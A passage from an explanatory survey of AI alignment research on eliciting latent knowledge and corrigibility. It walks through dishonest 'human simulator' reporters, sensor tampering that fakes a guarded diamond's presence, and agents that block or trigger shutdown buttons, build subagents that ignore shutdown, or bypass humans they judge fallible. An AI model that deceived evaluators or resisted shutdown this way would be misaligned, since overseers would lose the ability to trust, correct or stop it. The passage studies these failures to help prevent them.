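where Pr<sub>A</sub> is the probability in the agent's own causal model. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, and it can be wrong. One of their examples is a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. The referee ignores their accurate reports and disallows a good goal. The decision is honest but not truthful.

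Friedl and colleagues note that a question can also ask for something other than a best guess, such as a probability or an average. Even the best guess can depend on the question's wording. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the diamond is in the room, 35 percent that it is in a thief's bag and 25 percent that it is abroad. The honest answer to "Where is the diamond?" is "In the room", but the honest answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" is "No", because there is a 60 percent chance that it is somewhere else. Both answers meet the definition, but hearing only the first would badly mislead someone.

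Given a causal model and a question, the definition classifies every answer exactly. Friedl and colleagues base their choice of causal model on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that act optimally however conditions in their environment change. In almost all environments of a certain kind, such an agent must have learned the true causal relationships, and a nearly optimal agent must have learned them approximately. The behaviour of an almost perfect agent therefore largely determines the causal model. A less capable network's behaviour may fit several causal models about equally well, and the most probable answer may differ between them.

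The definition also leaves out limits on computation. Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make optimal use of their causal models, so an agent counts as believing everything its model implies, as in most formal theories of knowledge. Anyone applying the definition to a real system would have to decide how much reasoning to expect of that system.

### When the model lacks the questioner's concepts

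The most important assumption is that the agent's causal model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This excludes ontology mismatch, where the agent's concepts do not match the human concepts used in the question. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this exclusion and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

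Christiano and colleagues describe what an honest reporter should do in a simple case where a person and the predictor represent the world differently. The person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor has a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then reports which of the person's three categories that location falls in. In general, it applies a function that turns the predictor's variables into human ones.

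The right function can be clear even when the predictor's concepts are very different from people's. Christiano and colleagues give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. In their version, people see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid, and they have learned to think in terms of objects, such as a group of five live cells that travels diagonally. The predictor represents only cells. But each familiar object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells, so the translator can find the probability that an object is at a certain place at a certain time by adding up the probabilities of all the histories of the grid in which that pattern appears there at that time.

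The same example also contains a vaguer concept, "active", which people use as a catch-all for the confusing activity that results when objects collide. This activity seems to grow and shrink at random. But nothing in the grid is random, and it is not obvious which patterns of cells should count as active.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's thinking is organised in a way that people might not recognise as concepts, rather than being more detailed or more abstract than human thinking. They admit that they cannot precisely specify the translating functions in general, or even explain why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's model both make good predictions because both correspond to reality. On this view, the translator should go from the predictor's model to reality, and then from reality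 to the human's model. But they do not define what it means for a model to correspond to reality.

Friedl and colleagues' definition could cover these cases if we added the human variable to the agent's causal model as a function *f* of the variables already there. The honest answer would then be the most probable value of *f*. But somebody would have to choose *f*, and that choice would inherit the vagueness. If the predictor is certain that the diamond is sticking a third of the way out through the wall, the honest answer depends on which precise meaning of "in the room" *f* uses. If the diamond is on its pedestal, all the precise meanings give the same answer.

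The human simulator makes the definition harder than vague boundaries do. Like the direct translator, it is a function of the predictor's variables, and the two agree in every scene that people can judge correctly. If it counted as an admissible way of making "the diamond is in the room" precise, even a completed theft hidden behind a false picture would be a borderline case. People reject the human simulator immediately because the sentence is about the diamond, not what viewers believe. But a formal definition would need a rule that excludes it for every possible predictor, and so far people can only exclude it by judging each example.

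## What makes eliciting latent knowledge hard in the clear cases

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond abroad and left the camera replaying old footage. The predictor forecasts this footage correctly because part of its computation tracks the tampering. The diamond is not in the room, however precisely we define "in the room", and the predictor meets all seven informal criteria for knowing that it is gone. Even so, nobody has found a training method that guarantees an honest answer. The training data may not distinguish an honest reporter from a dishonest one. Even perfect data would not help if no efficient procedure could tell a plan that protects the diamond from one that fakes the camera footage.

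### Two reporters that fit the same data

The direct translator reports what the predictor's variables imply. The human simulator, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, works out what a person would conclude from the video so far, the AI's actions and the predicted video.

The table compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Scene | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
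|---|---|---|---|
| Guards catch the thief at the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | Yes | No | No |
| The thief replays old footage and takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |

The third scene would distinguish the two reporters, but people can't reliably label it. If they include it and mistakenly label it "Yes", the direct translator is penalized but the human simulator isn't.

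### What the impossibility theorems prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns this into two theorems. During training, an evaluator scores an answer 1 if it matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. The evaluator may be a person or an automatic check, so Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that says whatever the evaluator will believe. They call an agent robustly capable in training if it earns the highest possible expected score under each training condition.

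According to Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the truth, given what it observes, differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. For example, suppose that a thief has swapped the diamond for glass in 20 of 1,000 training scenes, and the evaluators always take the glass for a diamond. A reporter that recognises the glass and says so matches 980 labels, while one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts matches all 1,000. If the evaluators had instead mislabelled 20 scenes at random, the reporter could not have predicted which ones, and telling the truth would have been its best strategy.

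An agent counts as dishonest here if it gives any dishonest answers, so a dishonest agent might lie only about glass. The theorem also depends on Richens and Everitt's result that very capable agents learn the true causal relationships in their environment. It therefore holds for almost all environments in which the best behaviour depends on the conditions and the agent's answers can affect its score only directly. The theorem would not apply if the vault acted on the reporter's answers and the reporter's score depended on what happened next.

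Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. It also assumes that the training method is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. Exactly the same behaviour is best for both goals in training, so an agent with either goal is robustly capable. The two agents answer differently where the evaluator is wrong.

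The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which is that a method might produce any agent that does well in training. The evaluation simulator does well in training, so the method might produce it. This rules out a guarantee of honesty based only on feedback about behaviour. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the method is to produce the simulator, and it doesn't cover methods that choose between equally successful agents by examining their internal computation.

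Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer exactly and assume that agents make the best possible use of their causal models, so neither theorem depends on vagueness or slow computation. In Theorem 5.2 the developer lacks evidence, as with the two boxes on the scale. Even with unlimited computation, a developer who saw only the answers to training questions could not tell which agent the training had produced. But if the developer learned the truth about a single scene that fools the evaluator, one question about it would distinguish the honest agent from the simulator. In Theorem 5.1 the developer has misleading evidence, and correct labels would remove the problem.

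### Attempts to supply the missing evidence

One way to get better labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then report what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, so training now penalizes a reporter that imitates this viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands, and no human operator could stage such an attack to provide a label.

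Developers could also look at how a reporter reaches its answers, and penalise features that the human simulator has and the direct translator lacks. The simulator seems more complicated, because it has to model how people reason, while the translator only needs a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, and the simulator's size depends only on people, so with a large enough predictor a penalty on complexity could favour the simulator. For example, if the predictor represents the world as fields, the translator may have to get from fields to atoms and from atoms to solid objects before it can count the people in a room. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but other mismatches between human and machine concepts might have the same effect.

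Another possible penalty uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates the video last, and only the human simulator needs it, so developers could penalise reporters that rely on late results. This penalty can fail if a careful thief first tampers with the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has calculated that the tampering succeeds, it is certain that the diamond will look safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the diamond is certain either to be safe or to look safe can therefore rely on earlier results than an honest reporter needs.

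ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator ignores everything in that state except the predicted video. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

Each of these counterexamples defeats one kind of penalty, but they don't prove that every penalty must fail. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues said it was no longer clear that there was any fundamental difficulty, rather than a series of technical difficulties with particular methods.

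### When perfect labels would not be enough

Suppose that someone could label every scene correctly, however complicated. Training would then penalise the human simulator for its mistake about the old footage. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) points out that we might still be unable to train an honest reporter. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors, can only find reporters that are small and fast enough for the network to implement. If no efficient procedure distinguishes real safety from tampering, there is no honest reporter for gradient descent to find, however good the labels are.

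This obstacle is computational. An overseer with enough time could follow the predictor's calculation in full and see what happens to the diamond, but a reporter has to produce its answer with an amount of computation similar to the predictor's.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), written by Christiano, illustrates the problem with a test for prime numbers. The test uses Pierre de Fermat's result that if *n* is prime, then for any whole number *a*, the numbers *a*<sup>*n*</sup> and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. To test *n*, we pick a random *a* smaller than *n* and compare the two remainders. The prime 7 passes with *a* = 2, because 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. But 15 fails with the same *a*, because 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

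561 is 3 × 11 × 17, so it isn't prime, but it passes for every *a*. Fermat's result implies that if a prime *p* does not divide *a*, then *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. So *a*<sup>2</sup> leaves 1 when divided by 3, *a*<sup>10</sup> leaves 1 when divided by 11, and *a*<sup>16</sup> leaves 1 when divided by 17. Because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, *a*<sup>560</sup> leaves 1 in all three divisions, so *a*<sup>561</sup> leaves the same remainders as *a*. (If one of the three primes does divide *a*, both numbers leave 0 for that prime.) Two numbers that leave the same remainders when divided by 3, 11 and 17 also leave the same remainder when divided by 561, so 561 passes.

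Composite numbers that pass in this way are called Carmichael numbers. There are 646 of them below a billion, compared with about 51 million primes. A prime *p* passes the test because it has no smaller factors, while a Carmichael number such as 561 passes because of a coincidence between its factors.

A stronger test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s, shows that 561 is composite. It uses numbers from the calculation for Fermat's test. A computer can quickly find the remainder when 2<sup>561</sup> is divided by 561 by squaring repeatedly, with an extra doubling whenever the next exponent is odd. The table gives the remainder at each step.

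| Exponent of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 35 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 561 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder on division by 561 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 359 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 2 |

The last remainder is 2, so 561 passes Fermat's test. But the table also shows that squaring 67 gives a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only remainders of 1 and 560 could have squares that leave a remainder of 1. This is because 561 divides 67<sup>2</sup> − 1 = 66 × 68, and a prime that divides this product must divide 66 or 68. 561 divides neither, so it is not prime. The step also gives its factors, since 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68. For any odd number that isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible values of *a* show in the stronger test that it isn't prime.

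### How the primes correspond to the vault

The next table applies the analogy to the SmartVault.

| Numbers | SmartVault |
|---|---|
| A number passes Fermat's test | The predicted video shows the diamond |
| It passes because it is prime | The diamond is in the room |
| It passes because it is a Carmichael number | Someone has faked the picture |
| A search for a number that passes and meets a further condition | A search for a workable plan that leads to a good-looking video |
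| The Miller-Rabin test | An honest reporter |

Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing random numbers will hardly ever find one. The risk is greater when the search has a further condition. For example, if we ask a computer for a multiple of 11 between 500 and 1,000 that passes Fermat's test for every *a*, it can only return 561, which is a Carmichael number. Similarly, random plans might almost never tamper with the camera successfully. But if thieves keep improving and the diamond becomes harder to protect, more and more of the plans that lead to a good-looking video will fake it.

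For primes, there is an efficient way to tell the two mechanisms apart. In every example Christiano knew of in 2022 where a calculation could reach a result by two clearly different mechanisms, there was a known efficient way to tell which one was responsible. ARC's preferred plan was to show that sufficiently distinct mechanisms can always be told apart. But Christiano saw only about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

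He had two main reasons for doubt. First, the claim covers every possible computation, so failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it, especially while nobody can say exactly what makes two mechanisms distinct. Second, even if a good test exists, training may not find it. Mathematicians had Fermat's result for more than three centuries before they had an efficient test that identified Carmichael numbers as composite. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor that works like Fermat's test without finding the counterpart of Miller and Rabin's. The stronger test is more complicated, and nobody has a general procedure for turning the weaker one into it. ARC would count it as progress to find a way to describe the stronger test as a small modification of the weaker one, because a reporter might then be only slightly harder to learn than the predictor.

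If no efficient procedure can separate the mechanisms, many other approaches to alignment fail too. Researchers who study a network's internal workings could not tell which mechanism was responsible, however well they understood the rest of the network. One way to cope that Christiano discusses is to protect the sensors so well that tampering with them is harder than doing the job honestly. But an AI that controlled the computers storing the sensor data could change any record. Another is to make accidental tampering practically impossible, so that only a system deliberately looking for ways to tamper would find one. The part of the AI that proposes plans might then have to distinguish tampering from honest work, even if the predictor does not. Christiano notes that nobody has shown this, since a system might propose successful plans without telling the two apart.

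### Whether the model knows which it predicts

If no efficient procedure can distinguish tampering from success, it is unclear whether the predictor "knows" which of them it is predicting. Computational hardness then affects what counts as a solution, as well as how difficult it is to find one.

A program that tests whether 561 is prime using only Fermat's test illustrates the difficulty. It has calculated that 67<sup>2</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, which proves that 561 is not prime, but it does nothing with this result. By the informal criteria of Christiano and colleagues, the program does not know that 561 has smaller factors, because no feature that tracks this fact improves its performance.

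The alignment researcher Abram Demski has suggested a different definition, under which a system knows a fact if a short, fast program could extract it from a record of the system's computation. The program's length plus the logarithm of its running time must be below some limit *L*. On this definition, the Fermat program does know about 561, provided *L* isn't too small, because a few lines of code could find the 67 followed by the 1. Since the program has this knowledge under only one of the two definitions, this is a borderline case of knowledge, even though 561 is a clear case of a number that isn't prime.

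In the worst case that ARC considers, no short, fast program could extract the answer, so the predictor would not know about the tampering on either definition. One could then say that ELK does not cover such cases, because the predictor has no knowledge of the tampering to report.

Christiano refuses to exclude these failures from the alignment problem by definition. If people had a clear definition of knowledge, he could imagine using it to exclude some disasters, such as an AI starting a nuclear war in the way a similarly competent human might. But while "knowledge" remains vague, people could classify any failure they did not understand as a case in which the model did not know. The AI would still be choosing competent plans that disempower humanity, whatever people called the failure. The vault's owner cares whether the AI avoids plans that lose the diamond. That target stays clear in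 these cases because it does not mention knowledge, but it is also harder to meet because a method's failure can no longer be excused on the grounds that the model did not know.

### How complex an honest reporter can be

Demski and Christiano also discussed how much computation the direct translator might need. Demski pointed out that ELK's worst cases appear to include translators of unlimited complexity. Any training method searches only up to some level of complexity, so it could never find a translator beyond that level. If such cases were possible, ELK would be intractable, so a solution would have to include an argument that they are impossible.

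Christiano replied that the translator can be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms, because the predictor can be, but that he did not think it could be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. If a model knows only what it uses to make better predictions, the translator should need at most

(complexity of the predictor) + (a term that depends only on the human's model).

The first part covers the calculations that produced the knowledge, and the second covers putting the result into human terms. Christiano therefore hoped, but did not prove, that developers could train the predictor and the translator together for little more than the cost of training the predictor alone, which would make the method competitive.

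The bound depends on the narrow definition of knowledge. If the thief hangs a cloth over the camera, the predictor can forecast a dark picture without using anything about the diamond. It may then not count as knowing where the diamond is, even if it could easily have worked this out. A broader definition might count everything that follows from the predictor's variables, but then the bound fails. The predictor might represent every letter of an encrypted note in the thief's pocket. The note's meaning follows from those letters, but no efficient translator could report it.

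This bound is in some tension with Christiano's refusal to exclude failures by definition. The narrow definition limits the computation the translator needs partly by excluding facts the predictor doesn't use, and in the primality example the difference between the two mechanisms may be such a fact. Christiano told Demski that if someone found an impossible case, he would want to revise the problem statement explicitly instead of quietly restricting ELK to solvable cases.

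### ARC's bets in 2026

*Returning to ARC* describes two bets behind ARC's current research. The first, which Christiano considers very likely to be right, is that every behaviour of a computation has a good explanation. For example, a search algorithm might succeed 99 percent of the time when someone expected 1 percent. In nearly every such case in mathematics and physics, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it from how the system works. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Christiano can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but he cannot calculate the rate by analysing the network.

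The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Christiano gives this less than even odds. Mathematicians have found and explained many surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviours, and ARC hopes it can find their explanations too.

ARC had already given an argument for this bet in 2022. If an explanation had no more parameters than the network, developers could search for both at the same time, with a similar amount of computation for each. But explanations can be larger than what they explain. The rules of the Game of Life take about 200 bits, while a regularity in how the cells behave might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. That pattern can have a noticeable effect only if it often arises by chance in the simulation. A search that used as much computation as the simulation should therefore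 find it. This makes the bet plausible in one example, but ARC had no strong argument for it in the worst case.

Explanations would help with ELK if they could show that a picture had an unusual cause. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed using them to distinguish a diamond that really stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Researchers would first explain why the predicted video shows a diamond in scenes they trust, and then flag any new scene in which the diamond appears for a different reason. They would not need to identify the honest reporter. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a range of anomaly detectors. Some worked well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. These detectors lack the kind of explanation ARC is looking for, so the result is only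 weak evidence about the worst case.

According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher's personal overview, nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. It is hard to define what counts as a different reason. Suppose the diamond stays on its pedestal in every trusted scene. In a new scene, a thief's drone lifts it off and the AI's drone knocks it back. The camera then shows the diamond for an unusual reason, although nobody has tampered with anything. A definition would have to distinguish this scene from the one with the old footage. So one of the main proposals for answering the question about the diamond still lacks an exact definition, even when the question itself is clear.

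ARC is working on explanation first, where it can state some exact goals. One is to estimate a network's average output from its parameters, without running it on sample inputs. For simple networks with random parameters, ARC's algorithm does this more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs, so ARC plans to record this structure as it forms during training rather than look for it in the finished network. The overview says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

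## Corrigibility: which parts are defined and which are hard

If nobody can get an honest answer about the diamond, the vault's owner may settle for a corrigible AI, which people could switch off and repair when they become suspicious, even if they had specified its goals badly. Researchers have defined some of corrigibility's requirements precisely enough to prove that they conflict, but others rely on words such as "manipulate", which has no accepted definition.

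### The original demands

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things.

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
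- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues then narrow the problem to an agent with a shutdown button so that they can treat it mathematically. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected number. They want a utility function that meets five demands. For each demand, the table gives a clear case and a question that the wording leaves open.

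| Demand | Clear case | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down if someone presses the button | A program on one computer saves its work and turns off the power | What should an agent do if it is halfway through constructing a building? |
| 2. Have no incentive to prevent the press | Cutting the button's wire is a violation | Is it a violation to mention the reassuring facts first? |
| 3. Have no incentive to cause the press | Pressing the button itself is a violation | Is it a violation to report a fault that will make people press it? |
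| 4. Build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too | Making a copy without the shutdown code is a violation | How much effort should the agent spend on making them obey? |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Exact, once someone has written the goal as a utility function | What does "otherwise" allow the agent to sacrifice for the other demands? |

The first demand is precise for a program on a single computer, where anyone can check whether the program has stopped. The demand becomes vaguer as the agent does more in the world. Soares and colleagues point out that stopping all the machinery on a building site at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

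The word "manipulate" is vague. Soares and colleagues analyse one kind of manipulative action, in which the agent does worse on its normal goal in order to make the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. They say that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent obedient, and this might reassure the programmers enough that they don't press the button. That action fits the description, but nobody would object to it. Manipulation that doesn't set back the agent's normal goal doesn't fit the description.

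A definition of deception that is right about most cases might still be dangerous. If an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown and its utility function penalizes deception, it has an incentive to search for methods outside the definition that would change the programmers' beliefs. Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never has a reason to search. If that worked, nobody would need such a definition, because the agent would have nothing to gain from manipulating the programmers.

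### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique is an attempt to build such an agent. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> be the utility function for the agent's normal goal and *U*<sub>S</sub> one that rewards shutting down. Simply switching from *U*<sub>N</sub> to *U*<sub>S</sub> when someone presses the button can give the agent a reason to influence whether that happens. If normal operation is worth 10 points and shutting down 4, the agent gains by blocking the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by pressing the button itself, or by behaving so badly that the programmers press it.

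Armstrong's technique adds a correction that makes the two cases equally good. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, an agent that takes a first action *a* receives

- *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button
- *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

where

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

and E means the expected value. The first term compensates the agent for everything it would have achieved if nobody had pressed the button. The second cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. For any action, the agent therefore expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, and it will not pay even a tiny cost to change the probability of a press. If someone does press it, the agent shuts down, because *f*(*a*) is fixed by then and only *U*<sub>S</sub> depends on what it does next.

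The technique fails the fourth demand. Suppose the agent is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines obey shutdown commands, but doing so lowers its normal utility by one point.

| Design | *U*<sub>N</sub> if no press | *U*<sub>S</sub> if press | Correction *f* | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey shutdown commands | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
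| Machines ignore shutdown commands | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses machines that ignore the command. However badly *U*<sub>S</sub> rates that outcome, the correction grows to make up for it.

The technique can also violate the second and third demands. In another example from the same paper, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. But its expected total is always E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press], so it can do better by building a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, and the agent's expected total rises to 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to managing the news. If an existing arm pressed the button after heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it.

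More computation would not help, since the agent in these examples already calculates perfectly, and no fact is missing. The failure over the machines comes from the fourth and fifth demands. If "otherwise" means that the agent must act exactly as it would without a button until someone presses it, the two demands conflict, because the agent may not give up even one point to make the machines obey. On a looser reading it may give up some points, but nobody has specified how many. Soares and colleagues reject "at all costs", because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

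*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes causal indifference, a later version that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent rates its plan by *U*<sub>N</sub>, imagining that the button stays unpressed whatever it does. It then rates the same plan by *U*<sub>S</sub>, imagining that the button is pressed whatever it does, and adds the two ratings. In the table above, obedient machines score 99 + 0 = 99 and disobedient ones score 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent now chooses obedient machines. The arm no longer helps either, because imagining that the button stays unpressed does not change how the coin lands. However, Carey and Everitt note that such an agent has no incentive to inform the human properly. It has no reason to mislead the human about whether to press the button, but also no reason to correct the human's mistakes.

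### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to give the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. A robot considering an action has three options: it can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is not sure what that is.

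Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. If the human is rational and knows the action's value, they will allow it when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −20. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 6 points better than the robot switching itself off, the next best option.

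In general, the incentive to defer to a rational human is

min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] Pr(*U* < 0)}

where *U* is the value of the action. In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 8. Deferring beats switching off by 6 because the robot keeps the chance of a good result, and it beats acting by 8 because the robot avoids the chance of a bad one. The incentive is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad. It depends on the human's choice carrying information. If lightning were equally likely to disable the robot in either case, waiting for the lightning would be worth somewhere between −2 and 0, and the robot would do at least as well by switching itself off.

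The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The table adds a human who makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time.

| Robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a rational human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 98% chance of +10, 2% chance of −20 | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
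| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to anyone else. Even a robot that is 98 percent sure does better by bypassing a slightly unreliable human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result, and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident because of a programming mistake will also treat the human's objection as an error, and this is when people most need the switch. Carey and Everitt note that such agents may ignore instructions if they start with inaccurate beliefs about human values.

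Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justified was less useful, and that the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which the robot must be uncertain enough to defer to an irrational human but certain enough to be efficient. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's values only from their decision about the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, study those sources, and then decide for itself.

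The game defines deference exactly, but it takes the robot's objective from the human's utility function. The +10 and −20 are supposed to be what the action is worth to the human, and a rational human is one whose choices match those numbers. If people have no such function, the robot is uncertain about something that does not exist. Whether they have one is a question for value learning.

### Conflicting demands in Thornley's theorems

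In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He does not assume that the agent cares about human values or maximises expected utility. His first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions, in which a "lottery" means a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

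- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else it could choose.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step, and uses the prediction to judge its present actions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care in itself whether it tampered with the button, only about what else happens.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between two prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
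- Transitivity: if the agent ranks *X* at least as high as *Y*, and *Y* at least as high as *Z*, it ranks *X* at least as high as *Z*.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher probability of *X* and a lower one of *Y*.

An agent that meets all six and prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. For example, if the button has a 50 percent chance of being pressed when the agent leaves it alone and a 10 percent chance when the agent blocks it, blocking makes the future the agent prefers 40 percentage points more likely. An agent that prefers to shut down will try to get the button pressed for the same reason.

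An agent with no preference about the button would escape this theorem. The second theorem shows why it is hard to make such an agent useful. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, meaning that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it ranks a short run with two facts equal to a long run with one. It must then prefer a long run with two facts to the short run with two. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, and in most situations it will care whether someone presses the button.

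The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, as a useful agent probably should. If it expects a shutdown tomorrow morning, it will give up today's 50 facts and work instead on delaying the shutdown until it has found the 101.

Given these conditions, the demands conflict even if every term is precise and computation is fast, so resolving the conflict requires dropping a condition. Thornley examines the conditions and finds none that developers could clearly drop while keeping the agent both useful and safe to shut down. He is exploring dropping Completeness, which would let an agent have a preferential gap between two options. This differs from ranking them equal because a small improvement to one option need not make the agent prefer it. For example,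 someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm offers an extra hundred pounds a year. Similarly, a fact-finder could prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length, but have no preference between any short run and any long one.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to do this. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a button prolonged the game. The trained agents chose between the possible lengths almost at random, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the length they had chosen. Thorstad objects that choosing this way gives up some of the competence that the third demand requires. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets 100, while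 the neutral agent averages 50.5. The loss can be arbitrarily large, although it arises only when the agent's own actions affect how long it runs. Dropping Completeness therefore reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems apply once someone has asked the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, but prefer dropping it once its owner tells it to. A shutdown request might likewise convince an agent that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had blocked the button after a request, so it would not meet the third of Thornley's six conditions. This is a good reason to doubt that most capable agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's main concern. It helps less under the worst-case standard, because a breaker can describe an agent that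 doesn't care what people want, and the builder would have to explain why the training method could never produce it.

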